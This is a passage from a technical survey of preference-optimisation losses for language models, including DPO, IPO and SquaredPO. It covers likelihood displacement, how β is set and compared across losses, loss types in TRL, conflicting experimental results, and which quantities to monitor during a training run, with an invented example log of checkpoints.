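Guo and colleagues report that PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, reporting each method's best results over the same range of β values. PRO scored 6.06 on MT-Bench against 5.52 for DPO, and 29.0 against 19.2 on IFEval. The two were nearly level on the ARC science questions (61.3 and 61.8) and in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with a judge model (19.6 and 19.8). The search over β makes this comparison fairer than most, and the large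 gain on IFEval is unlikely to be due to chance.

In another experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dataset with DPO gave much longer responses as training went on, and its win rate dropped. Response length and win rate both stayed steady under PRO. These runs all used β = 0.1, however, and DPO might have done better with a larger value.

PRO adds $\eta$ as a setting. Its general form also has a separate weight $\alpha$ on the regulariser, and for preference pairs an optimal model is guaranteed to exist when $\alpha$ is at least $1/\eta^2$. Guo and colleagues also ran a test with separate good and bad labels instead of pairs, in which they removed 99% of the good examples. Increasing β up to a hundredfold did not fix the model's poor performance, but raising $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 17.5 increased its win rate from 5.6% to 57.2%.

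### Changing the divergence

DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log z$, comes from the KL divergence. Here $z$ is the response's probability ratio, $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so $\log z$ is its log-ratio. Other divergences give other rewards. Take a function $h$ with $h(1) = 0$ and measure the distance between the two models by

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, h(z)$$

The choice $h(z) = z \log z$ gives the KL divergence. With a general $h$, the derivation of DPO leads to a reward of $\beta h'(z)$, plus a constant for each prompt, and to the loss

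$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h'(z_w) - \beta h'(z_l)\big)$$

For the KL divergence, $h'(z) = \log z + 1$. The ones cancel, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. For most other divergences, the loss isn't a margin loss, because it depends on the two ratios separately.

The chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues (2025) limits how far a response's probability can rise above its reference level. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as using $h(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z-1)^2 + z \log z$, which replaces DPO's $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the response's probability to its reference probability. At β = 1, raising a response's reward by 5 from its value at $z = 1$ requires a ratio of about 148 under DPO, since $\log 148 \approx 5$. Under the chi-squared method it requires a ratio of about 4.5,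 since the reward starts at 1 and $4.5 + \log 4.5 \approx 6$.

In the rising pair, the preferred response has a ratio of 20. At β = 0.1, this increases the scaled margin from 0.5 to 2.5 and cuts the loss from 0.474 to 0.079, so raising that response's probability further would reduce the loss only slightly.

Limiting the rise in a response's probability doesn't prevent displacement, because the method hardly differs from DPO when the probability falls. In that case $z$ is close to zero and $\log z$ dominates. Lowering the reward by 5 requires a ratio of 0.018, compared with 0.0067 under DPO. In the displaced pair, both ratios are below one in a hundred million and the loss is 0.474, exactly as under DPO.

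According to Pipano and colleagues, the derivation works only if $h'(z)$ goes to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero (assuming it has a limit there). Otherwise the optimal model can give some responses a probability of zero, and the formula for the reward no longer holds for them. The plain chi-squared function, $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-1)^2$, doesn't meet this condition because its derivative only falls to −1, but adding $z \log z$ fixes this. They also say that $h$ doesn't have to be convex, although earlier work assumed it did.

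The other condition, for resistance to displacement, is that $h$ has its minimum at $z = 1$ or above. This condition rests on the result that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises distance from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. Asadi and colleagues proved this result for DPO, and Pipano and colleagues extended it to other divergences.

Under the weaker objective, a model can move probability to the best unseen response at no cost. It does so until a response in the dataset is worth keeping where it is, which happens when

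$$h'(z) = \frac{r(x, y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any unseen response. With countless unseen responses, at least one probably has a higher reward than the preferred response. The right-hand side is then negative, and $z$ lies below the minimum of $h$. For the KL divergence, the minimum is at $1/e$, so the preferred response loses at least 63% of its reference probability. For the chi-squared method it is at 0.57, which makes the loss at least 43%.

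A minimum at 1 or above removes this forced fall below the reference level. Pipano and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Their own method, SquaredPO, meets it with $h(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log z)^2$ and a reward of $\beta (\log z)/z$. This reward peaks when the preferred response has gained 1 nat, and beyond that point the loss pushes its probability back down. Dividing by $z$ also makes the reward fall steeply when a response loses probability, so a 2-nat drop lowers the reward by 14.8β instead of 2β.

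The displaced pair shows why meeting the condition isn't enough. The preferred response's reward is very negative, but the rejected one's is nearly 200 times as negative. The difference is large and positive, so the loss is practically zero and doesn't raise the preferred response's probability again. SquaredPO can only help by keeping training from reaching this state.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on pairs of summaries. The preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Among preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, it kept falling in every later epoch for 99.6% under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

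For quality, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 512 posts with those of the reference model. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO's performance stays level while DPO's collapses, but SquaredPO never clearly beats the model it started from. After one epoch, the three methods score almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The table therefore mainly shows that SquaredPO protects against training too long.

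Some of that protection may come from the scale of β. All three methods used β = 0.01, a value chosen for DPO. At that value, DPO needs a margin of 400 nats to reach a scaled margin of 4, while SquaredPO reaches 4 once the rejected response has lost 4.5 nats, even if the preferred response's probability hasn't changed. SquaredPO's gradient therefore fades after a far smaller change to the model, as DPO's would with a much larger β. SquaredPO and the chi-squared method have no setting besides β, but the same β allows very different amounts of change under each loss.

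## Setting β and comparing losses on equal terms

At β = 0.1, the squared loss has a target of 10 nats, the smoothed logistic loss with ε = 0.1 has a target of 22, and the plain logistic loss has none. An experiment that gives every loss the same β therefore varies the strength of restraint as well as the shape of the loss. Tang and colleagues derived a rule for translating β from one loss to another. It describes the start of training well but can mislead later, when the tail of the loss function matters more.

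### Translating β near zero margin

While all margins are small, the second-order approximation of $f$ around zero applies to the whole dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

As before, the first-order term is a push towards larger margins and the second-order term is a penalty on leaving zero. Completing the square turns the sum into a constant plus

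$$\frac{f'(0)^2}{2f''(0)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[(\kappa\beta\rho - 1)^2\right], \qquad \kappa = \frac{f''(0)}{|f'(0)|}$$

Near zero, any loss with some curvature there behaves like a squared loss with $\kappa\beta$ in place of β, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty relative to the push. For the logistic loss, $\kappa$ is ¼ divided by ½, or 0.5, so DPO at β = 0.1 starts out like the squared loss at β = 0.05.

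The approximation implies a target margin of $1/(\kappa\beta)$. If only a share $p$ of raters prefer $y_w$, both the push and the implied margin are multiplied by $2p - 1$. The next table compares these margins with the true optimum for each loss, in nats at β = 0.1.

| Loss | $\kappa$ | Implied, all agree | True, all agree | Implied, 80% agree | True, 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.5 | 20 | infinite | 12 | 13.9 |
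| Savage | 0.5 | 20 | infinite | 12 | 13.9 |
| Squared | 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | 10 | 10 or more | 6 | 6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 10 | infinite | 6 | 6.9 |
| Hinge | 0 | none | 10 or more | none | 10 |
| Tan, main term | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3.4 |

With 80% agreement, the rule comes within about 15% of the true optimum for every loss except the hinge. It also gives the correct conversion factor between the logistic and exponential losses at any level of disagreement, because the exponential optimum is always half the logistic one. The rule fails when all the labels for a pair agree, which includes every pair with only one label.

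### Where the tail matters

By this rule, the exponential loss should hold the model as close to the reference as the squared loss does, and the hinge loss should hold it least. The summarisation experiments of Tang and colleagues matched neither prediction. At large β, the exponential loss restrained the model about as weakly as the logistic loss, and the hinge loss restrained it more.

The slopes at larger margins explain both results. For one pair with one label, where $ct$ is training time as before, the scaled margin at $ct = 100$ is 4.57 under the logistic loss, 4.62 under the exponential loss, and 1 under the squared and hinge losses. The first two values are close because the logistic and exponential curves have almost the same tail. The exponential loss resembles the squared loss only in the first steps. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, but its slope drops to zero at $u =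 1$, and the expansion does not capture that corner.

Tang and colleagues found the best win rates at a β of about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, and about 10 for most of the others. According to the rule, the logistic loss should need twice the β of the squared loss, so the results agree with it in direction but not in size. The β values they mention are all powers of ten, so the experiment may be too coarse to distinguish a factor of two from a factor of ten. The logistic optimum is also uncertain, because elsewhere they report its best overall performance at a β of about 1.

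Even algebraically equivalent methods can need very different values of β. Gaikwad sorted 33 preference methods by a canonical form and placed conservative DPO and robust DPO in the same class as DPO, with IPO in another. His equivalence concerns which responses a method ranks higher, but conservative DPO has a finite target, while the robust DPO loss falls without limit.

### A penalty on the data and the KL divergence

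Even converting β perfectly from one loss to another would match only the penalty on margins in the dataset. The RLHF objective instead penalises the KL divergence, which is an average over responses sampled from the trained model.

Tang and colleagues connect the two through their gradients. If we draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently from the trained model and hold these samples fixed while differentiating, then

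$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[\nabla\, \tfrac{1}{4}\rho(y, y')^2\right]$$

(They print ½ instead of ¼, an algebraic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) So reducing the KL divergence amounts to reducing squared margins between the model's own responses. A margin loss instead reduces squared margins between the responses in the dataset, which another model may have written.

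The penalty and the KL divergence can differ widely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 0.01 each, and two responses outside the data 0.49 each. If training moves all the probability of one outside response to the other and leaves the pair's probabilities unchanged, the margin and the penalty stay at zero, but the KL divergence is 0.68 nats. If training instead raises the preferred response's log-probability by 2.5 nats, lowers the rejected one's by 2.5, and scales down the outside responses proportionally to compensate, the squared margin is 25, but the KL divergence is only 0.21 nats.

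The data penalty and the KL divergence are both zero at the start of training, when the trained model equals the reference. Tang and colleagues therefore expected them to move together at first and separate later. In a simple model built from Gaussians, they found that the data penalty had minima far from the reference, where gradient descent could get stuck with a large KL divergence. In language models trained with the squared loss, the two quantities moved together at large β but much less closely at small β.

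They also argue that small changes in the penalty produce much larger changes in the KL divergence, because the KL divergence varied ten times as widely in absolute terms. But the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3, so both varied by a factor of 100. The loose relation at small β is better evidence that a margin loss controls the KL divergence poorly.

### β as a learning rate

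β also changes how fast training moves, because the first push on every pair is proportional to it. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, confirmed this with plain gradient descent on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. At the first step, the gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2%.

A small β should permit a large departure from the reference model, but it also slows the departure. In Kruzhilov's experiment, the final KL divergence per token was 0.54 for β = 0.01 and 0.83 for β = 0.002. At still smaller values of β, it fell, and the model ended close to the reference. Kruzhilov explains the peak by assuming that updates stop having an effect once the gradient falls below some threshold. Under this assumption, the final margin is largest when β is about 4.6 times the threshold, and training never starts when β is below twice the threshold.

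The earlier growth formula for a single pair, $u + e^u = 1 + ct$, gives the same pattern without a threshold. The factor $c$ is proportional to β², so the formula gives the final margin at each β for a fixed learning rate and training time. The table sets $ct = 100$ at β = 0.1.

| β | Final scaled margin $u$ | Final margin $\rho$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 44 |
| 0.029 | 2.0 | 69 |
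| 0.1 | 4.57 | 46 |
| 1 | 9.21 | 9 |

In this model, the margin is largest at the β for which the scaled margin equals 2. In Kruzhilov's threshold model, the peak is at a scaled margin of 1.3. So if a run ends with scaled margins well below 1, lowering β further will probably keep the model closer to the reference, contrary to the usual advice.

The slowdown is strongest under plain gradient descent, because Adam-type optimisers largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient. Kruzhilov still saw it with AdamW, but only at very small β. It is unlikely to be the main concern at the customary β of 0.1.

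The loss is a poor guide to how far a model has moved from the reference model, so choosing β by the lowest validation loss would be a mistake. The loss depends only on β times the margin, so halving β and doubling the margin leaves it unchanged. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the other with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

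Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta\rho}}{2}$$

The minimum stays where it was, but the slope at zero is now −½ for every β. Under plain gradient descent, this change is the same as multiplying DPO's learning rate by $1/\beta$, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it leads to a better optimum. Over eight random seeds on another dataset, the two versions showed no statistically significant difference once their learning rates were matched.

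Dividing each margin loss by $\beta|f'(0)|$ makes their shapes easier to compare by giving them all an initial slope of −1. Without this step, the squared loss is initially four times as steep as the logistic loss at the same β, and the hinge loss is twice as steep.

### Four ways to write the IPO loss

The squared loss has several forms, and the same value of its constant can mean different things in each. Azar and colleagues write IPO as $(\rho - 1/(2\tau))^2$. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) uses the same formula but calls the constant β, as does the training code of the chip company Cerebras. Asadi and colleagues write $(\beta\rho - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, and Tang and colleagues write $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$.

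In its overview of methods, *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) lists IPO as $(\rho - \tau)^2$, where τ is the target itself, but its experiments use the same form as Tang and colleagues. The table sets the constant to 0.1 in each form.

| Loss | Target margin (nats) | Slope at zero margin |
|---|---|---|
| $(\rho - 1/(2\tau))^2$ | 5 | −10 |
| $(\beta\rho - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ | 5 | −0.1 |
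| $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$ | 10 | −0.2 |
| $(\rho - \tau)^2$ | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Logistic, for comparison | none | −0.05 |

Setting β in Tang and colleagues' form to twice the τ in Azar and colleagues' form gives the same target but a different slope. With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, both targets are 5 nats, but the slopes at zero are −10 for Azar and colleagues' form and −0.4 for Tang and colleagues'. Under plain gradient descent, a learning rate that suits the first form would therefore be 25 times too low for the second, and one that suits the second would be 25 times too high for the first.

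In Azar and colleagues' form, τ takes the place of β and also has the opposite effect on the initial push. The slope at zero is $-1/\tau$, so lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the push ten times as strong, whereas the same change in β makes DPO's push a tenth as strong.

This matters even with Adam if the loss has an added anchor term, because Adam rescales the combined gradient, not each term separately. At the start of training, a log-likelihood term with a weight of 1 is much stronger than the DPO loss at β = 0.1 but only a tenth as strong as the IPO loss at τ = 0.1. Switching the margin loss while keeping the same anchor weight may therefore change which term dominates.

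### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

So far, the log-probability of a response has been a sum over its tokens. Some training code divides this sum by the number of tokens, which changes the effective β by far more than a factor of two.

Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and τ = 0.1. IPO's target margin is 5 nats for the whole response if token log-probabilities are summed, but 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats in total, if they are averaged. Training would rarely reach the larger target. If the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −150 nats, it can contribute at most 150 nats to the margin. The rejected response would have to lose the other 850, making each of its tokens about 70 times less likely on average.

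Over the range that training reaches, the averaged loss is close to a straight line. A total margin of 40 nats is an average of 0.2 nats per token, where the slope is −9.6, compared with −10 at the start. The loss therefore pushes the margin up almost as strongly as it did at the start. The reason for choosing a squared loss is that it pulls the margin back when it overshoots the target, but here the margin never gets that far. With averages, a target of 5 nats per response would require τ = 20.

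Averaging also gives each nat more weight in the shorter response. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 300. A nat gained by the preferred response then adds three times as much to the averaged margin as a nat lost by the rejected one. If their log-ratios are −20 and −25, the summed margin is 5, but the averaged margin is $-20/100 + 25/300$, or about −0.12. The pair therefore counts as badly ranked under the averaged loss, which pushes harder on it. An averaged loss is a margin loss only when the two lengths are equal. It offers some protection against likelihood displacement when the preferred response is shorter, and less than usual when it is longer.

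A reliable way to tell whether an implementation sums or averages log-probabilities is to take a partly trained model, compute the summed margin of one pair by hand and check which version gives the reported loss. If both responses have 200 tokens and the summed margin is 5, the loss at τ = 0.1 is 0 with sums and about 24.8 with averages. The initial loss can't distinguish the two, because all margins start at zero and the loss is 25 either way. Reading the formula in the code isn't always enough either. Cerebras's loss function, for instance, takes four log-probabilities as inputs, so the answer depends on the function that computed them.

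### The loss types in TRL

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for preference training in the open-source library TRL, lists 15 loss types, all with a default β of 0.1. The next table covers the types most relevant here, for pairs with a single label.

| Loss type | What β means | Lowest loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| `sigmoid` (default) | the β of DPO | infinite margin |
| `hinge` | reciprocal of the threshold | margin of 10 nats or more |
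| `ipo` | the τ of Azar and colleagues | margin of 5 nats, if the code sums |
| `sppo_hard` | scale of each response's log-ratio | log-ratios of +5 and −5 |
| `robust` | the β of DPO | infinite margin |
| `sigmoid_norm` | scale of the averaged margin | infinite margin |

Changing the loss type from `hinge` to `ipo` without changing β therefore halves the margin at which the gradient reaches zero. The documentation doesn't specify whether `ipo` sums or averages log-probabilities, so anyone who relies on its target should run the test above or read the code of the installed version.

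`sigmoid_norm` divides by the number of tokens. At the default β of 0.1, a scaled margin of 4 would require an average margin of 40 nats per token, so the loss would stay in the almost straight part of the logistic curve throughout training. `sigmoid_norm` therefore needs a much larger β than `sigmoid`, roughly 200 times larger for responses of 200 tokens.

The label-smoothing setting can also mislead. Hugging Face describes it as a parameter of `robust` and of `exo_pair`, another loss type. For `robust`, it is the probability that a label is wrong, and the loss applies an unbiased correction that pushes margins up faster than DPO does. This is the opposite of conservative DPO, which gives margins a finite target.

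TRL can combine several losses, including a supervised term called `sft`, and weight each one separately. Each weight defaults to 1, so the advice about anchor terms applies here too.

### Head-to-head experiments on loss shape

Tang and colleagues conclude that the shape of the loss makes little difference once β is chosen to suit it, but Agarwal and colleagues find the squared loss better than the logistic loss. Both groups trained T5 models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same optimiser and batches of 32 pairs, so some other difference between their experiments must explain the disagreement.

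| | Tang and colleagues, controlled test | Tang and colleagues, human labels | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 11-billion-parameter preference model | human raters | human raters |
| Judge | the same preference model | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Losses | six | six | logistic and squared |
| Values of β | 0.01 to 100 | wide range | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 and 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
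| Finding | similar best results | similar best results | squared loss better |

In the controlled test, Tang and colleagues compared each model with a strong baseline on 256 prompts. All six losses reached about the same peak win rate at about the same KL divergence, though at different values of β. To estimate the best each loss could do at a given β, they took the 90th percentile of its win rates during training, which excludes most of the harm from overtraining. The exponential loss did slightly better than the others, but they doubt the difference is significant. With 256 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 3 percentage points.

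With human labels and 2,000 test summaries, the standard error fell to about 1 point. Nearly every loss did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, and peak win rates were again similar. When Tang and colleagues compared the losses at β = 0.1, most performed nearly equally, and they concluded that the choice of β mattered more than the loss. The gap between the squared loss and the others had mostly disappeared. The best β was also lower than in the controlled test, so a β that works well on one dataset won't reliably work well on another, even for the same task.

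Agarwal and colleagues used a T5 model with 770 million parameters. (Tang and colleagues give the size of theirs as 700 million in one place and 110 million in another.) Agarwal and colleagues regularly compared their model's summaries with the reference model's over 20,000 steps. Under the logistic loss, performance peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. Under the squared loss, it rose at a similar rate and peaked after a similar number of steps, but stayed at that level. The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell under each loss, but far more steeply under the logistic one.

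They credit the curvature of the loss, meaning its second derivative. Their theorem assumes that the model class contains an ideal model and that the data cover the responses this model would write. If the trained model's loss is within $\epsilon$ of the ideal model's, the KL divergence between the two is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon/c}$, where $c$ is the curvature. Where the loss is flat, a small error in the loss can correspond to a large error in the margin. With respect to the scaled margin $u$, the squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The logistic loss has a curvature of $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.25 at zero and shrinks like $e^{-u}$ as $u$ grows.

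At the end of training, the average margin was 73 nats under the logistic loss and 4.7 nats under the squared loss. At β = 0.1, the logistic margin scales to 7.3, where the loss's curvature is 0.00066.

That last number, 4.7, is odd for β = 0.5, the value they used for the squared loss's results, because the target would then be 2 nats and the loss pulls larger margins back towards it. It would fit β = 0.1, where the target is 10 nats and an average of 4.7 would mean that labels on similar pairs agree about 73% of the time. The reported margins may therefore come from a different run than the win rates.

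The curvature account has two further weaknesses. First, each loss has a different ideal model, so a tighter bound for the squared loss means that training gets closer to that loss's own ideal. Second, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the squared loss assumes a less realistic preference model than Bradley–Terry, one in which win probability rises linearly with the margin.

Low curvature may also be a result of the training settings. The logistic loss is flat at a scaled margin of 7.3, but the run reached that margin because of its β, learning rate and length.

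Those choices probably explain most of the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues used a learning rate three to ten times that of Tang and colleagues, which makes margins grow faster under a loss with no target. They also judged whole runs, whereas Tang and colleagues looked for the best checkpoints. A loss that reaches the same peak as another and then collapses will look equal when judged by its best checkpoint and much worse when judged over the whole run. Even in the results of Agarwal and colleagues, performance under the logistic loss improved about as fast as under the squared loss until it peaked.

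Their search over β was also narrow. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, the lowest of the three values, so a lower one might have done better still. The grid leaves out 10, where the logistic loss performed best in the controlled test of Tang and colleagues. The squared loss performed about equally well at all three values, which suggests that it tolerates a poor choice of β as well as late stopping.

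The judge's instructions may also have widened the gap. Agarwal and colleagues told Gemini to act as a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". They don't report summary lengths, but DPO made responses much longer in the dialogue experiment by Guo and colleagues. If DPO also made the summaries much longer here, Gemini would have penalised them heavily under those instructions.

More recent comparisons do little to settle the question because most, including those by Nishimori and colleagues and by Pipano and colleagues, hold β fixed. Kruzhilov's matched runs vary the scale of the logistic loss but not its shape.

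The truncated quadratic loss could test two explanations for why the squared loss avoids collapse, because it matches the squared loss up to the target but has no curvature beyond it. If preventing collapse requires curvature across the whole range, the truncated loss should fail in a long run at a high learning rate. If the loss only needs to stop increasing the margin at some finite value, it should stay as stable as the squared loss. Tang and colleagues found that the two losses kept the model about equally close to the reference, which favours the second explanation, but their learning rates may have been too low to cause a collapse.

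## Checking a training run for trouble with likelihoods

People who train with DPO usually watch three curves: the loss, the average margin and the ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. All three depend only on margins, so they can improve while the preferred responses become less likely. If the log-likelihood of every preferred response falls by 20 nats and that of every rejected response falls by 30, each margin still grows by 10 nats and none of the three curves gets worse.

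### What to record

The simplest check to add is a separate plot of each of the two log-ratios, since the training code already computes both to get the margin. Many papers multiply them by β and call the result an implicit reward. At β = 0.1, a reward of +2 is a log-ratio of 20 nats, so runs with different values of β are comparable only in nats.

The plots should also include both log-ratios for held-out pairs, which the model never trains on. If the preferred log-ratio rises on training pairs but falls on held-out ones, the model is probably memorising responses. If it falls on both, training to make rejected responses less likely is probably also making preferred ones less likely, because both depend on the same weights. Long responses tend to have larger log-ratios and can dominate an average, so it helps to plot the share of preferred responses whose probability has fallen below its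 value under the reference model.

The average margin can also hide a group of misranked pairs. An average of 10 nats could mean that every pair is near 10, or that 90% of pairs are at 12 and the rest at −8. In the second case, under the logistic loss at β = 0.1, the pairs at −8 supply a quarter of the total gradient weight.

This concentration increases during training. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, summed the weight DPO gave each pair over a whole run. With GPT-2 models and 1,000 pairs, the top 10% of pairs held about 11% of the total weight early on and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. A histogram of margins, or just the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, shows which pairs training still acts on. The pairs at the low end are worth reading because some may be mislabelled.

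To estimate the KL divergence, one samples a response from the trained model for each of several hundred held-out prompts, scores it under both the trained and reference models, and averages the log-ratios. Responses from the dataset can't replace these samples because their average log-ratio can be negative (log-ratios of −20 and −25 average −22.5), and a KL divergence is never negative. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that under DPO and IPO, the KL divergence can grow without limit if the reference model covers the possible responses poorly.

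A model can lose variety even when its KL divergence from the reference model is low. Suppose the reference model divides its answers evenly between two kinds, and the trained model gives the second kind only 0.1% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.69 nats. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's samples, is 2.76 nats and keeps growing as the second kind becomes rarer. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* uses the forward version as a penalty because its training data come from the reference model. One can compute the forward version from stored reference samples without generating new text.

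A judge should also compare the sampled answers with the reference model's, and the record should include the length of the answers. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) compares DPO with SimPO, a variant that averages log-probabilities over tokens and uses no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, starting from Llama 3 8B, DPO had the higher raw win rate (39.5% against 37.7%), but its answers were 8% longer on average. After a correction for length, SimPO had the higher win rate (44.0% against 41.8%).

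Measuring variety requires several answers to the same prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning by the distances between their sentence embeddings. They followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. In the Instruct version, the DPO stage removed 23% of the base model's variety. In the Think version it removed only 4%, but supervised fine-tuning had already removed 62%. Without a measurement from before preference training, a reader could wrongly attribute that earlier loss to DPO.

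Counting distinct words and phrases can miss a loss of variety in meaning. On story-writing prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lost variety may also have been wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers separately. On IFEval, 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers, but on the coding benchmark MBPP only 38% did. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models are more varied than the text they should match.

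### An invented log of four checkpoints

The numbers in this log are invented. They are averages over held-out pairs for a DPO run at β = 0.1, with log-ratios, margins and KL divergence in nats. The win rate is against the reference model on 500 prompts.

| Step | Preferred log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Accuracy | KL on own samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
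| 500 | +2 | −4 | 6 | 0.52 | 74% | 4 | 55% |
| 1,000 | +4 | −10 | 14 | 0.40 | 82% | 9 | 61% |
| 1,500 | +1 | −24 | 25 | 0.30 | 87% | 20 | 60% |
| 2,000 | −9 | −49 | 40 | 0.27 | 89% | 45 | 51% |

Margin, loss and accuracy are all best at step 2,000, but the preferred log-ratio peaks at step 1,000. Over the next 500 steps, the preferred log-ratio falls by 3 nats and the rejected log-ratio falls by 14, so the margin grows by 11. Jian and colleagues measured the same rise and fall for the preferred response in their small Qwen model.

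The time to act is step 1,500, the first checkpoint at which the preferred log-ratio has fallen. The preferred response is still 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, so an alert for log-ratios below zero would not trigger until step 2,000. By then the win rate has dropped 10 points from its peak. At step 1,500 the win rate has dropped only one point, which is well within its standard error of about 2.2. The KL divergence is more informative at that step because it has more than doubled without any gain in quality.

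Acting here means pausing the run and comparing samples from steps 1,000 and 1,500. If the later samples are no better, it makes sense to go back to step 1,000 and either stop there or continue with a larger β or an anchor term. This requires a saved checkpoint from step 1,000.

### When a fall starts to do harm

A small fall in the preferred response's likelihood can accompany better answers. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and used a reward model to judge answers to 433 prompts. Answers were more varied and had a higher win rate when the likelihood fell slightly, but the win rate was lower when it fell further. Models with higher likelihoods did better on factual questions, so the acceptable fall depends on what the model is for.

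One of the two warning signs that Shi and colleagues found in the next-token probabilities is the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, which is highest when all ten are equally likely. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy first rose and then fell, and it often began to fall at about the same time as the win rate.

If there are only two possible tokens and the preferred one starts with a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits. It rises to 1 bit when the two tokens are equally likely, and falls back to 0.47 bits when the other token reaches 0.9. The change from rising to falling entropy therefore marks the point where another token overtakes the preferred one.

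Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, which made the output more random. Both signs take little compute to measure at every checkpoint. But the evidence comes from one family of models and a private reward model, so when the entropy changes direction, it is better to read samples than to stop the run automatically.

### From pattern to cause

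| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Margin still growing late in training | A loss with no finite target, on pairs with one label each | Stop earlier, lower the learning rate, or use a loss with a finite target |
| Both log-ratios falling | Pairs that are too similar, or pushes against responses that are already unlikely | Remove the most similar pairs, add an anchor term, or limit the push on the rejected response |
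| Margins held back at the target on easy pairs | The squared loss penalises overshoots | Use a loss that is flat beyond the target, or give each pair its own target |
| Preferred probability rising while samples lose variety | An anchor term that is too strong, or memorised responses | Lower the anchor weight, train for fewer epochs, or take preferred responses from more sources |

The first two patterns often occur together but need different remedies. A finite target doesn't by itself stop both log-ratios from falling, and an anchor term doesn't always stop the margin from growing.

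The third pattern is easy to mistake for ordinary convergence because both produce a histogram with a peak near the target. Tracking individual pairs distinguishes the two, because if the squared loss is limiting the margins, they pass the target and then return to it. Lowering β would also let these margins grow, but it would raise the target for every other pair too.

Comparing training and held-out pairs helps to identify the cause of the fourth pattern. If the preferred log-ratio rises steeply only on training pairs, the model is memorising them. If it rises on both and the samples still grow more alike, the preferred responses themselves may be too uniform. Karouzos and colleagues suspect a similar cause in supervised fine-tuning, where the Think model learned from only two teacher models and lost far more variety than the Instruct model.

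### ACPO and the preferred response's lost gains

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses while training InternVL3, a vision-language model. They trained for one epoch on 320,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.1. Under DPO, the preferred reward rose at first, declined after about step 1,000 and ended near +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25.

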